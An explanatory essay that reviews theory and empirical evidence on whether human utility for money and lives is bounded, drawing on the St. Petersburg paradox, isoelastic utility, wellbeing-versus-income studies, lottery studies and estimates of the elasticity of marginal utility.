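# Is human utility for money and lives bounded? The empirical evidence

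## What does it mean for utility to be bounded, and could data show it?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes a person values more. It is bounded above if it never exceeds some fixed finite number, however good the outcome. If utility for money is bounded, even a trillion trillion dollars has at most some fixed multiple of the utility of a comfortable fortune. If utility for lives is bounded, each further rescue adds less as more people are saved, and the total never passes a certain level.

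Whether utility is bounded matters most where stakes are huge and probabilities small, because only unbounded utility lets a large enough prize justify giving up almost anything for a tiny chance of it. The human evidence comes from wellbeing surveys, gambles, game shows, payments to save animals and judgments about death tolls, and much of it shows that people care less about each extra unit. This diminishing sensitivity doesn't establish a bound, because utility can grow ever more slowly and still exceed any limit. Utility may also keep growing while people's answers fail to track the numbers, as when someone offers the same sum to save a thousand animals as to save a hundred thousand.

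### What the scale measures

Most of the theory concerns decision utility, which an observer infers from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility theory holds that people choose the act with the highest expected utility. Experienced utility is wellbeing as people feel or report it. Someone may work hard for a tenth billion and feel no better for having it, so an upper bound on one kind of utility would not establish an upper bound on the other.

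Decision utility has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice between gambles and keeps a bounded function bounded. Choices between sure things reveal less than choices between gambles because they show only the order of preference. For example, the functions x and x/(1 + x) rank all sums of money identically, but x grows without limit while x/(1 + x) never reaches 1. The fact that people always take more money over less therefore can't show whether their utility is bounded, and the evidence has to show how much better one outcome is than another.

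### Slower growth without a ceiling

Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit adds, such as one more dollar. The idea that it falls as people get richer came out of a puzzle about a coin game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the standard version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

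In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér offered two solutions to the St. Petersburg paradox, only one of which bounds utility. He suggested that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from an enormous sum than from 10 or 20 million coins, which puts a ceiling on utility. He also suggested that the value of money might grow as its square root. In Cramér's version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, the square root makes the game worth as much as a sure 2.9 coins. But square-root utility has no ceiling. A million coins bring 1,000 units of utility, a trillion bring a million units, and enough money can reach any level. The logarithm that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 has no ceiling either.

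Two centuries later Karl Menger pointed out that bigger prizes revive the puzzle. If the prizes grow fast enough to make up for falling marginal utility, the average utility is infinite again. Such prizes can be constructed for any unbounded utility function but not for a bounded one. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) therefore argues that the axioms of expected utility theory force a choice between ruling out such lotteries and bounding the utility function, and it explores the second option. This argument is about what consistent preferences require, not what people's preferences are like. Utility can also be unbounded even if no outcome has infinite value, contrary to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests at one point. The logarithm, for example, gives every finite sum a finite utility but still rises past any level.

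Economists usually work with one family of curves, isoelastic utility:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η), with u(c) = ln c when η = 1.

Here c is consumption (or income, or wealth) and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when c rises by one per cent. Under expected utility, η also equals relative risk aversion, a measure of caution towards gambles over a given proportion of one's money. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, showed that the logarithm belongs at η = 1 because, when the curves are put on a common scale, they approach it as η approaches 1 from above or below.

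Isoelastic utility has a ceiling only when η exceeds 1. Each doubling of c adds 2^(1−η) times as much utility as the doubling before, so the total gain from repeated doublings is finite only when that factor is below 1. At η = 2 the factor is ½. If the first doubling adds 1 unit of utility, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. At η = 1 every doubling adds the same amount, so the total has no limit. At η = 0.5 each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the last, so the total again has no limit.

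| η | u(c) | Ceiling | Value of a ten-billion-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2√c | none | about 241,000 |
| 1 | ln c | none | 33 |
| 1.1 | −10 / c^0.1 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| 1.5 | −2 / √c | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | −1 / c | 2 | 2 |

The two right-hand columns measure utility from a person's present position, in units of the utility that the first doubling adds. Levy (2024) reports in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* that published estimates of η mostly lie between 0 and 2, so they fall on both sides of the line.

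An isoelastic utility function has a ceiling only when η is above 1, but whenever η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero. When η is below 1, utility has a floor at zero consumption but no ceiling. A function with both a floor and a ceiling needs η below 1 for the very poor and above 1 for the very rich, which an isoelastic function can't have because its η is constant. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* therefore ties its doubly bounded functions to relative risk aversion that increases with wealth.

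### A test in terms of choices

Under expected utility, a person's utility is bounded above if there is some sure gain that she prefers to a fixed chance of any prize, however large.

Suppose a person maximizes expected utility and prefers a sure gain x to a chance p of winning a prize y, however large y is. If we set the utility of her present position at zero, then p·u(y) is never more than u(x), so u(y) is never more than u(x)/p. For example, if she would take a sure $1 million over a 1-in-100 chance of any sum, then no amount of money has more than 100 times the utility of $1 million for her. Conversely, if her utility is unbounded, then for any x and any p some prize has utility above u(x)/p, and she will gamble for it.

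Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. They prove that under expected value theory, recklessness is equivalent to unbounded value. Wakker gives an example of bounded utility. For a person with utility 1 − 1/x (which is η = 2), $2 for sure has utility one half. An even chance of $1 or $M has an expected utility of half of 1 − 1/M, which is less than one half for every M, so she would keep the $2 however large M is.

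The test depends on the words "however large". Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who offers a dying man a series of trades, each of which multiplies his remaining happy years by ten and cuts the probability of getting them by a tenth of one per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years. If he refuses to continue at some point, his utility may still be unbounded. For example, a man whose utility grows as the logarithm of his years has unbounded utility, but he would stop after about a thousand trades, with a 37 per cent chance of 10^1,000 years. He would have kept trading if the devil had raised the prizes fast enough, so refusing one series of offers shows only that those offers were too small.

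People also refuse gambles for reasons outside the utility function. Beckstead and Thomas discuss two, risk aversion beyond what the shape of the value function implies and the discounting of small probabilities. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon treated any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because he thought a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar risk of dying within the day. Someone who reasons this way will turn down a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, whether or not his utility is bounded.

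Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, includes such distortions in its description of how people choose. It replaces utility over total wealth with a value function over gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. The function flattens as gains grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, and people typically give small probabilities too much weight. If a person treats a 1 per cent chance as though it were 5 per cent, then preferring a sure million to that chance of anything implies that nothing is worth more to her than 20 times the value of the million, instead of 100 times. If she rounds the chance down to zero, we learn nothing about her value function from the refusal. Tests that use even odds are therefore more reliable than tests that use long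 shots.

### Why a finite set of choices cannot settle it

No experimenter can offer every prize, and this is a more basic obstacle than the cost of running the experiment. Suppose Ann's utility is ln w at every level of wealth, where w is her total wealth in dollars. Bob's utility is also ln w up to $1 million, but above that it is ln(1,000,000) + 1 − 1,000,000/w. The two pieces of Bob's curve meet with the same slope, but his utility can never exceed the utility Ann gets from about $2.7 million. Ann and Bob make identical choices between all gambles on final wealth of up to $1 million, so no number of such choices could show which of them has bounded utility.

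Above $1 million, Ann and Bob soon choose differently. Suppose each must choose between a sure $1 million and an even chance of $100,000 or Y. Ann gambles once Y passes $10 million, while Bob refuses at any Y. If an experimenter can offer at most $20 million and Bob refuses the gamble even at that prize, that rules out Ann's utility function for him, but he could still have another unbounded one. Carol's utility, for example, matches Bob's up to $20 million and then grows as 0.05 times the logarithm of wealth. She would refuse every gamble the experimenter can offer, but would accept one with Y at about $10^19. Whatever the largest prize tested, an unbounded function can match Bob's up to that prize and differ only beyond it.

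In practice, researchers fill the gap with an assumed formula, and their choice can determine whether utility appears bounded. In an invented example from Wakker, a patient faces gambles between living 50 more years and living 10. The patient values a 75, 50 or 25 per cent chance of the 50 years the same as 29, 19 or 13.5 years for certain, respectively. A researcher who considers only positive powers of x (η below 1) will find that the best fit is poor, approaches the logarithm and has no ceiling. The exponential form 1 − e^(−0.064x) fits much better and has a ceiling. The power form with η = 1.52 fits almost perfectly and also has a ceiling. But all possible years beyond 50 are together worth 8 per cent of the gain from 10 years to 50 on the exponential curve, and 76 per cent on the power curve.

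Prospect theory has the same difficulty. Its value function is zero at the reference point, and Wakker notes that this allows only power functions with positive exponents, since the others fall to minus infinity there. Functions with positive exponents have no upper bound, so a researcher who fits the usual power form has ruled out a bound before looking at any data.

The estimate of η also depends on what c includes. In another of Wakker's examples, a person values an even chance of $200 or $400 at $299, a dollar less than its average. If c is the prize alone, this implies η = 0.06 and no ceiling. If c also includes $100,000 the person already owns, the same answer implies η = 20 and a ceiling very close by. Including existing wealth creates another problem because, as *Anomalies in expected utility theory* explains, refusing small favourable bets under expected utility implies refusing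 large ones that almost nobody would refuse.

Within the tested range, however, data can reveal a great deal about the curvature of utility with few assumptions about its formula. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) uses experiments in which people spread a budget over assets that each pay out in one possible state of the world. An expected utility maximiser buys each asset until the marginal utility of its payout is proportional to its price divided by its probability. Her purchases therefore reveal how far marginal utility falls between one amount and another. The fall in log marginal utility divided by the rise in the log amount is her average relative risk aversion over that interval. In one worked example, the average is 0.5 between the first two amounts and 1 between the next two, so no isoelastic function, which has constant relative risk aversion, can fit. The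 method then finds the narrowest band of relative risk aversion that would explain all of a person's choices. In data from a large experiment, the band was tight for the vast majority of subjects, and for many of them its upper edge could lie below 2.

These results are strong for the amounts people chose, but whether utility has a ceiling depends on amounts they did not choose. Utility is bounded if relative risk aversion stays above 1 by some fixed margin at every wealth past a certain point, and unbounded if it stays at or below 1. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) belongs to a line of work on when estimated preferences approach the true ones as observations accumulate, but more observations below $1 million would not help tell Ann from Bob.

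### A ceiling and a limited supply

For money, we can get around part of this problem because the supply is limited. Levy puts the wealth of the whole world at about $10^15, which is ten billion times the wealth of a person who owns $100,000. If that person has logarithmic utility, owning everything on Earth would add ln(10^10), or about 23 units, to her utility, while doubling her wealth would add 0.69. She would prefer a sure gain of $26,000 to a 1 per cent chance of all the wealth in the world. Her utility is unbounded, but a bounded function that follows the logarithm up to $10^15 and is flat from there on would lead her to the same choices among all prizes that exist.

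So for money, whether utility is bounded can matter less than how far η is from 1. In the table, utility is unbounded at η = 1 and bounded at η = 1.1, but a ten-billion-fold rise is worth 33 times as much as the first doubling at η = 1 and 13 times as much at η = 1.1. At η = 0.5, where utility is also unbounded, the same rise is worth 241,000 times as much as the first doubling.

Levy uses the same limit on wealth to argue that η must lie between 0.75 and 1.15. With η below 0.75, a person would give up a sure $10 million for a 1 per cent chance of owning the world and a 99 per cent chance of being left with $1. With η above 1.15, she would prefer a sure total wealth of $1 to an even chance of one cent or the whole world. Levy thinks very few people would make either choice. He is probably right, but this judgment rests on introspection because nobody can run the experiment. The upper limit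 is also stronger evidence against a constant η than against bounded utility. It depends on how steeply utility falls between a dollar and a cent, so a function whose η rises from below 1 among the destitute to above 1 among the rich could avoid the absurd choice and still be bounded.

Lives are a harder case than money. About eight billion people are alive, so if only living people count, the logarithm of the number saved also cannot exceed about 23. But Beckstead and Thomas consider larger payoffs, such as the number of good lives that people might bring into existence or the flourishing of a civilisation over a long future. Those quantities have no obvious maximum, so a logarithmic utility function and a bounded one can recommend very different choices about them.

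## Does wellbeing stop rising with income?

Wellbeing surveys are evidence about experienced utility. They have an advantage over gambles because researchers can ask people who already earn $500,000 a year how they feel, without offering anyone a prize that large. If surveys found a point beyond which more money brings no further wellbeing, which economists call satiation, experienced utility for money would have a ceiling. In 2010, two researchers reported that Americans' daily emotions stop improving at an income of about $75,000, but others have disputed that figure since.

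The dispute is about the shape of the curve when wellbeing is plotted against the logarithm of income. On a plain dollar scale, almost every curve seems to level off, because an extra $10,000 matters less to someone earning $200,000 than to someone earning $20,000. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal percentage increases in income, so a logarithmic relationship appears as a straight line, which would flatten if wellbeing stopped rising. One natural log unit is a 2.7-fold increase in income, and a doubling is 0.69 units.

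### A plateau at $75,000

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to Gallup telephone polls of Americans in 2008 and 2009. It separated emotional wellbeing, the feelings of everyday life, from life evaluation, what people think of their lives when they stop to judge them. To measure emotional wellbeing, interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt enjoyment, worry, stress and other emotions "during a lot of the day yesterday". To measure life evaluation, they asked people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

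Life evaluation kept rising with income across the survey's whole range, but emotional wellbeing barely differed between the top two income groups. People with household incomes above $120,000 were only about a third of a percentage point more likely to report positive feelings than people on $90,000 to $120,000, and the gap for sadness and worry was smaller still. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the two groups together included about 113,000 people. On the life evaluation ladder, the top group scored 0.23 points higher than the group below it, which scored 0.23 points higher than the next group down.

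Kahneman and Deaton reasoned that if people on $90,000 feel as good as people on $120,000 or more, wellbeing must stop rising somewhere in the next band down, between $60,000 and $90,000. The famous $75,000 is the midpoint of that band. They also pointed out that they had compared different people, not the same people as their incomes changed, so a raise from $100,000 to $150,000 may well make someone happier.

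### Real-time reports

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults at random moments, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1,725,994 reports, average wellbeing rose almost linearly with log income. The slope was 0.109 standard deviations of wellbeing per log unit up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. The participants were volunteers and not a representative sample, but their incomes closely matched the census distribution.

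The correlation between log income and wellbeing was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in wellbeing between people.

Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes/no questions, because someone who already says yes to enjoyment and happiness can't report feeling any better. In the surveys that found a plateau, over 70 per cent of responses from people with the lowest incomes were already at the highest level of positive feeling, as were well above 80 per cent of responses from people with higher incomes. On his continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of responses were at the top.

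He and Kahneman then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) ranked people by happiness within each income group and measured how happiness at each rank, on a 100-point scale, changed with income. At the 15th percentile, the unhappy end, happiness rose by 1.9 points per log unit of income below $100,000 and by 0.3 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slopes were 1.3 below $100,000 and 1.2 above it. At the 85th percentile the slope was steeper above $100,000.

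The plateau existed only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. Killingsworth and colleagues argued that the Gallup questions had in effect measured unhappiness. They compared the questions to a dementia test, which can grade the severity of dementia but can't rank healthy people because nearly all of them pass. They suggested that money does little to relieve the miseries that remain above an income of $100,000, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

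Freedom from misery has a ceiling, because a person who reports no sadness cannot report less, but happiness may not have one. Killingsworth's 2021 data fit this reading, since higher incomes were associated mainly with fewer bad feelings below $80,000 and mainly with more good feelings above it.

The reanalysis doesn't trace anyone's utility function, however, because the unhappy 15 per cent of people on $50,000 are not the same individuals as the unhappy 15 per cent of people on $200,000. Killingsworth also estimated that the slope was more than four times as steep among people who rated money as important (one standard deviation above average) as among people who rated it as unimportant (one below). A straight line for the average could combine people whose wellbeing levels off with people whose wellbeing keeps rising.

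The slopes are also per log unit of income, not per dollar. If the slope is constant, an extra dollar adds only a tenth as much wellbeing at $200,000 as at $20,000. For the dollar to add the same at both, the slope would have to be ten times as steep at the higher income. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, nonetheless take the 2023 results to mean that the marginal utility of income is no lower at high incomes than at low ones. But among people in the middle of the happiness ranking, the slope did not change significantly. A constant slope per log unit means logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling.

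### A jump or a bend?

Killingsworth and colleagues took their $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study, adjusting for inflation. *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) instead estimated the threshold from the data. It fitted one straight line to the people below each possible threshold and another to the people above it, then chose the threshold with the smallest total squared error. This was about $200,000, and the fitted line above it was flat. Bennedsen called this some evidence for a plateau but said more research was needed before drawing definite conclusions.

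His method, like that of the 2023 reanalysis, fits two lines that do not have to meet. Suppose seven income groups, each earning twice as much as the one before, have average wellbeing of 60, 61, 62, 63, 65, 65 and 65. Two separate lines fit these numbers perfectly, one rising by a point per doubling of income and the other flat at 65. But this fit implies that wellbeing jumps by one or two points somewhere between the fourth and fifth groups and then stops rising. If we require the lines to meet at the fourth group, the best fit rises by about 1.2 points per doubling up to that group and 0.7 after it. The first fit is flat at the top only because the jump accounts for the gain between the fourth and fifth groups.

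Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026) applied this restriction to the same app data in *Connecting the dots*, a working paper from the University of Magdeburg. Their results for four positions of the bend are below, in standard deviations of wellbeing per log unit of income.

| Bend at | Slope below | Slope above | Standard error of slope above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
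| $200,000 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| $300,000 | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| $500,000 | 0.117 | −0.276 | 0.223 |

With a bend at $200,000, wellbeing no longer plateaus but keeps rising, and the slope above the bend is not significantly lower than the slope below it. The 15th percentile is still flat above the bend, much as in the 2023 reanalysis. Derlin and colleagues then estimated the bend's position from the data, as Bennedsen had. The best position was $500,000, above which the estimated slope is negative. The median also flattens there, and wellbeing at the 15th percentile falls significantly.

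The last two rows are weak evidence for a plateau, though. The slope above $300,000 is close to zero, but it is so uncertain that it could be the same as the slope of 0.118 below $300,000. Above $500,000 there is only one income group, about 400 people, and Killingsworth assigned all of them an income of $625,000. If they earned $1 million on average, their income would be about three times as far from $500,000 on the log scale, and the fall in wellbeing would be about a third as steep.

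Continuity is reasonable to require, since nobody expects a person's mood to jump when her income passes $200,000. The unconnected lines fit the scores somewhat better, but they have an extra free parameter, and Derlin and colleagues describe the difference as modest. They don't claim to have settled whether satiation exists. They think the true curve is unlikely to be two straight lines, connected or not, and they recommend smoother models.

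Even below $200,000, where the line looks straightest, the data can't distinguish logarithmic utility from a bounded curve. With η = 1.1, for example, utility is bounded, but its slope per log unit of income would fall by only about 11 per cent between $45,000 and $137,500, the range that contains the middle half of Killingsworth's sample. The standard error on the slope above $100,000 is 15 per cent of the slope, so a decline of that size could easily go unnoticed.

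### Comparing earners with millionaires

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024), released without peer review, compares 33,269 US workers with two wealthy samples from older studies, because only 1.2 per cent of the app's users earned more than $500,000. One sample was 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, each worth more than $125 million, and the other was 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million. The wealthy were significantly happier than workers earning more than $500,000, and the gap between them and middle-income workers was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income workers. The richest group's happiness was about 58 per cent of the way from the poorest group's level to the top of the scale.

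Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that life satisfaction on a 7-point scale averaged just above 4 for low-income workers and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups. Nobody had asked the wealthy groups about their feelings from moment to moment, so the comparison can't settle the dispute about daily emotions. In 2010 Kahneman and Deaton had already found that life evaluation kept rising with income.

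The change from income to wealth makes it hard to compare the millionaires with the people in Killingsworth's survey. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) describes the larger sample of millionaires, which a research firm recruited in 17 countries for a financial institution. Only a quarter of them lived in the United States, and more than a third reported a personal income below $50,000 a year. Many would have counted as low earners in Killingsworth's survey, so the two samples cannot be placed on a single scale of money.

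Among the millionaires, average satisfaction varied only from 5.79 to 5.97 across wealth bands from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. People with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with less, and people with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied. Yet Killingsworth's figures imply a gap of well over a point between middle-income workers and the wealthy. Reaching a few million dollars may bring a large gain in security, with further millions adding little. But the middle-income workers and the millionaires came from different surveys, so this pattern could also come from differences in country, in who agreed to take part, or in how the surveys presented the question.

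The Forbes study offers a check on the 2024 comparison because it also surveyed average earners from the same areas. Donnelly and colleagues report that the very rich were somewhat happier than those neighbours, but the difference was small. A sample of 49 people is too small for a precise estimate, but comparing people who answered the same survey is safer than comparing answers across surveys decades apart. The 2024 comparison is therefore some evidence against an early plateau in life satisfaction, and much weaker evidence about how far satisfaction keeps rising.

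### Does money cause the difference?

All of these studies compare people who have more money with people who have less. Cheerfulness may raise people's earnings, and good health may raise both income and mood. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and momentary wellbeing. Higher incomes may give people that control, but well-paid jobs may also provide it independently of the pay.

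Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides which players get the money. The early studies were small. Donnelly and colleagues describe one from 1978 in which 22 winners, who won about $480,000 on average, were no happier than non-winners from the same areas. In another, from 2007, 137 people who won about $200,000 on average had more mental stress in the year of the win but slightly better psychological wellbeing two years later.

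Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed a much larger group of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They fixed their analysis in advance and compared winners with matched controls. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives overall, and the gain lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, players rated their happiness from 0 to 10, and the mental health index covered anxiety, concentration and sleep, among other things.

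Lindqvist and colleagues give the best evidence here that money itself raises life satisfaction and that the gain is more than the brief pleasure of a windfall. The money changed people's judgments of their lives more than their feelings, which supports the distinction Kahneman and Deaton drew between the two in 2010. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, income also correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with momentary wellbeing (0.09).

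But lottery studies can't easily show whether wellbeing has a ceiling, because they measure the effect of one large gain, usually for people who presumably had fairly ordinary incomes before they won. To find out whether wellbeing levels off at $500,000 a year, researchers would need to study large random windfalls among people who already earn that much.

### Richer people and richer countries

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people in a country are happier than poorer ones, yet countries do not necessarily become happier as they grow richer. *The Easterlin paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2024; updated in May 2026 with the same main results) re-examined this paradox using answers to the Gallup World Poll's ladder question from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. Across individuals, other things equal, one log unit of income went with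 0.4 more points on the ladder, or about 0.3 points per doubling. A simple comparison across countries gave 0.6 points per log unit.

When Oparina and colleagues controlled for social variables such as health and social support, income no longer had a significant independent effect on wellbeing among rich countries, either between countries or within them over time. In poor countries, income raised wellbeing in both comparisons. Results for middle-income countries were mixed.

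This resembles satiation at the national level, but it has other possible explanations. Richer countries can afford better health care, so holding health constant removes one way income could improve people's lives. Another common explanation of the paradox is that people care about their income relative to other people's, in which case a raise doesn't help if everyone gets it. If only rank mattered, wellbeing from income would have a ceiling, since nobody can rank higher than first, but anyone below the top would still gain by overtaking others.

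### What a scale with a top can show

Every survey in this dispute used a scale with a highest answer, which limits what the answers can show about unbounded utility. If a person's rating rises by 0.4 ladder points per log unit of income, someone at 7 needs 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 more log units to reach 10. Her income must therefore grow by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800, which would take her from $75,000 a year to about $136 million. Another doubling should raise her rating to about 10.3, but the highest answer she can give is 10.

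The straight line therefore has to end somewhere, even if wellbeing itself keeps rising. It should start to bend well before the average reaches 10, because some people are already on the top rung when the average is 7, and their answers can't go any higher.

Reported wellbeing can therefore flatten near the top of a scale while true wellbeing keeps growing. Suppose a person's true wellbeing is W and she reports 10 × W/(1 + W). When W is 1 she answers 5, when it is 9 she answers 9, and when it is 99 she answers 9.9. As W grows without limit, her answers approach 10 but never reach it. The ladder question may encourage people to answer like this, because it defines the top as the best possible life for the person answering. Someone who becomes rich may imagine a better "best possible life" than before, and so stay on the same rung although she feels better off.

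A plateau in the middle of a scale would be much stronger evidence of satiation, because people could have given higher answers but didn't. Killingsworth's app data come closest to testing this. In every income group, fewer than 0.5 per cent of people had average scores at the top of the scale, and the continuous line shows no plateau for people in general up to $200,000. There is too little evidence to say whether wellbeing plateaus above $300,000.

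## How fast does the value of extra consumption fall?

In Killingsworth's data, wellbeing rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income. This corresponds to η = 1, the highest value at which isoelastic utility has no ceiling. Economists have many other estimates of η, which governments need to decide how much more a pound is worth to a poor household than to a rich one, and how heavily to weigh costs that will fall on a wealthier future. Most averages of these estimates are above 1. If η had the same value above 1 at every level of consumption, utility for money would be bounded.

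### Saving, food and insurance

Most estimates come from how people spread their consumption over time. A higher real interest rate gives households a reason to postpone some spending, because money saved today buys more later. But the faster a household's marginal utility falls, the less attractive it is to consume less now in order to consume more later, so a household with a high η barely responds to interest rates. Researchers measure how much faster consumption grows when the rate is one percentage point higher, and under isoelastic utility this response equals 1/η. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) reports a response of 0.63 in British data from 1975 to 2011, which implies an η of about 1.58, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.99.

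The method assumes that households can borrow and lend freely. A family that can't get a loan will not bring spending forward when rates fall, and a researcher may mistake its credit limit for a high η. Also, η is calculated as 1 divided by the response, so when the response is small, a small error in measuring it changes η a lot. If the true response is 0.1, η is 10, but an estimate of 0.02 gives an η of 50, and an estimate of −0.05 gives −20.

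Another method, which the economist Ragnar Frisch set out in 1959, uses the demand for a single good, usually food. It assumes that the utility people get from food does not depend on what else they buy. In that case a 1 per cent fall in the marginal utility of money has the same effect on food purchases as a 1 per cent fall in the price of food. Comparing the response to income with the response to price then shows how far an extra 1 per cent of income lowers the marginal utility of money:

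η = κ(1 − wκ) / ε

Here κ is the percentage rise in food purchases when income rises by 1 per cent, ε is the percentage fall in food purchases when the price of food rises by 1 per cent (if people are compensated for the lost purchasing power), and w is the share of the budget spent on food. For Britain between 1964 and 2010, Groom and Maddison estimated κ at 0.393, ε at 0.106 and w at 0.147, which gives η of about 3.5. A version that built in the assumption about food gave 3.57, but with a standard error of 2.19, so they concluded that the method was too imprecise to be useful for the UK. They also repeated an old warning that the formula tends to produce believable values between 1 and 3 even when its assumption is false.

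Insurance is the only source here that involves risk, so it comes closest to the decision utility that a test of boundedness needs. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so someone who is only mildly averse to risk will leave part of her wealth uninsured. In a model by the economist George Szpiro, the uninsured share equals the insurer's margin over claims, divided by η. With a margin of 30 per cent, a person with η = 1 leaves 30 per cent of her wealth uninsured and a person with η = 2 leaves 15 per cent. Groom and Maddison estimated η at 2.19 from a short series of British data on premiums, claims and wealth.

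### Taxes, happiness and experts

Some researchers infer η from income tax. They assume that governments set tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility, which implies

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

A tax that takes 22 per cent of someone's income, and 32 per cent of her last pound, implies an η of about 1.55. Groom and Maddison estimated η at 1.52 from the tax due at different levels of British earnings between 2000 and 2010.

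This is weak evidence for a ceiling. The formula gives 1 when the marginal and average rates are equal, so any progressive tax system yields a value above 1, whatever the shape of people's utility. Governments also set taxes with work incentives and elections in mind. Where a single top rate applies to all income above a threshold, the average rate rises towards the marginal rate as income grows, and the implied η falls towards 1. Groom and Maddison's figure of 1.52 weights each earnings band by its number of taxpayers. They got 1.27 without the weights, which gives more influence to the top bands, where there are few taxpayers.

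Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from experienced utility, measured by reported happiness or life satisfaction. Using six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, they found the value of η that best fitted people's answers, controlling for age, sex, education, marriage and work. The six estimates lay between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26, with an interval from 1.16 to 1.37. The estimates agree closely, although η = 1 could not be ruled out from four of the six surveys taken alone.

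Layard and colleagues also checked whether the top of the answer scale compresses differences in happiness. In a German survey that questioned the same people every year, happier people's answers varied less from year to year. If their true happiness varies as much as anyone else's, the upper part of the scale must be compressed. Correcting for this lowered η only from 1.26 to 1.24. But happier people may have steadier moods, in which case no correction is needed.

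Their result is slightly at odds with Killingsworth's. With η = 1.26, the gain in wellbeing per log unit of income should shrink by about a quarter between $45,000 and $137,500, but Killingsworth found almost the same slope above and below $80,000. He measured momentary feelings, and Layard and colleagues mostly measured overall judgments, so both could be right. Layard and colleagues also excluded the 5 per cent of people whose incomes were furthest above what their circumstances predicted and the 5 per cent furthest below, because they treated those incomes as probable errors or temporary swings. Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to people with unusually large incomes.

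*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of academics who had published on how to value the distant future. Of these, 173 recommended a value of η for public projects with effects over more than a century. Their answers ranged from 0 to 5, with a mean of 1.35. The median was 1, so at least half recommended a value that, if η is constant, implies utility has no upper bound. But Drupp and colleagues deliberately left the meaning of η open, and an economist thinking about fairness between generations may choose a different number from one thinking about gambles.

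### The average and the spread

A meta-analysis published in 2023 pooled 158 American and British studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average η was 1.61, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.18 to 2.05. Since the whole interval is above 1, this looks like good evidence that utility for money has a ceiling.

The estimates vary a lot between groups of studies. Studies of consumption over time averaged 1.7 and studies of demand for goods averaged 1.2. Older studies averaged 1.9, while those since 2000 averaged 1.1. When the researchers allowed for all such differences at once, none was statistically significant, and they took this as support for using 1.61 throughout. But the data are so noisy that a real difference between old and new studies could easily fail to reach significance.

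Individual estimates vary even more. Among those based on consumption over time, 26 per cent were above 5 and 14 per cent were negative. A negative estimate would mean that an extra dollar is worth more to people as they get richer. Some of this variation is expected, because the estimates come from dividing 1 by small and uncertain numbers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates left the average unchanged, so it does not depend on the extreme values.

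The interval from 1.18 to 2.05 describes uncertainty about the average η, and η may vary far more between people. If η is 0.8 for one person in five and 1.8 for the rest, the average is 1.6, but one person in five has unbounded utility.

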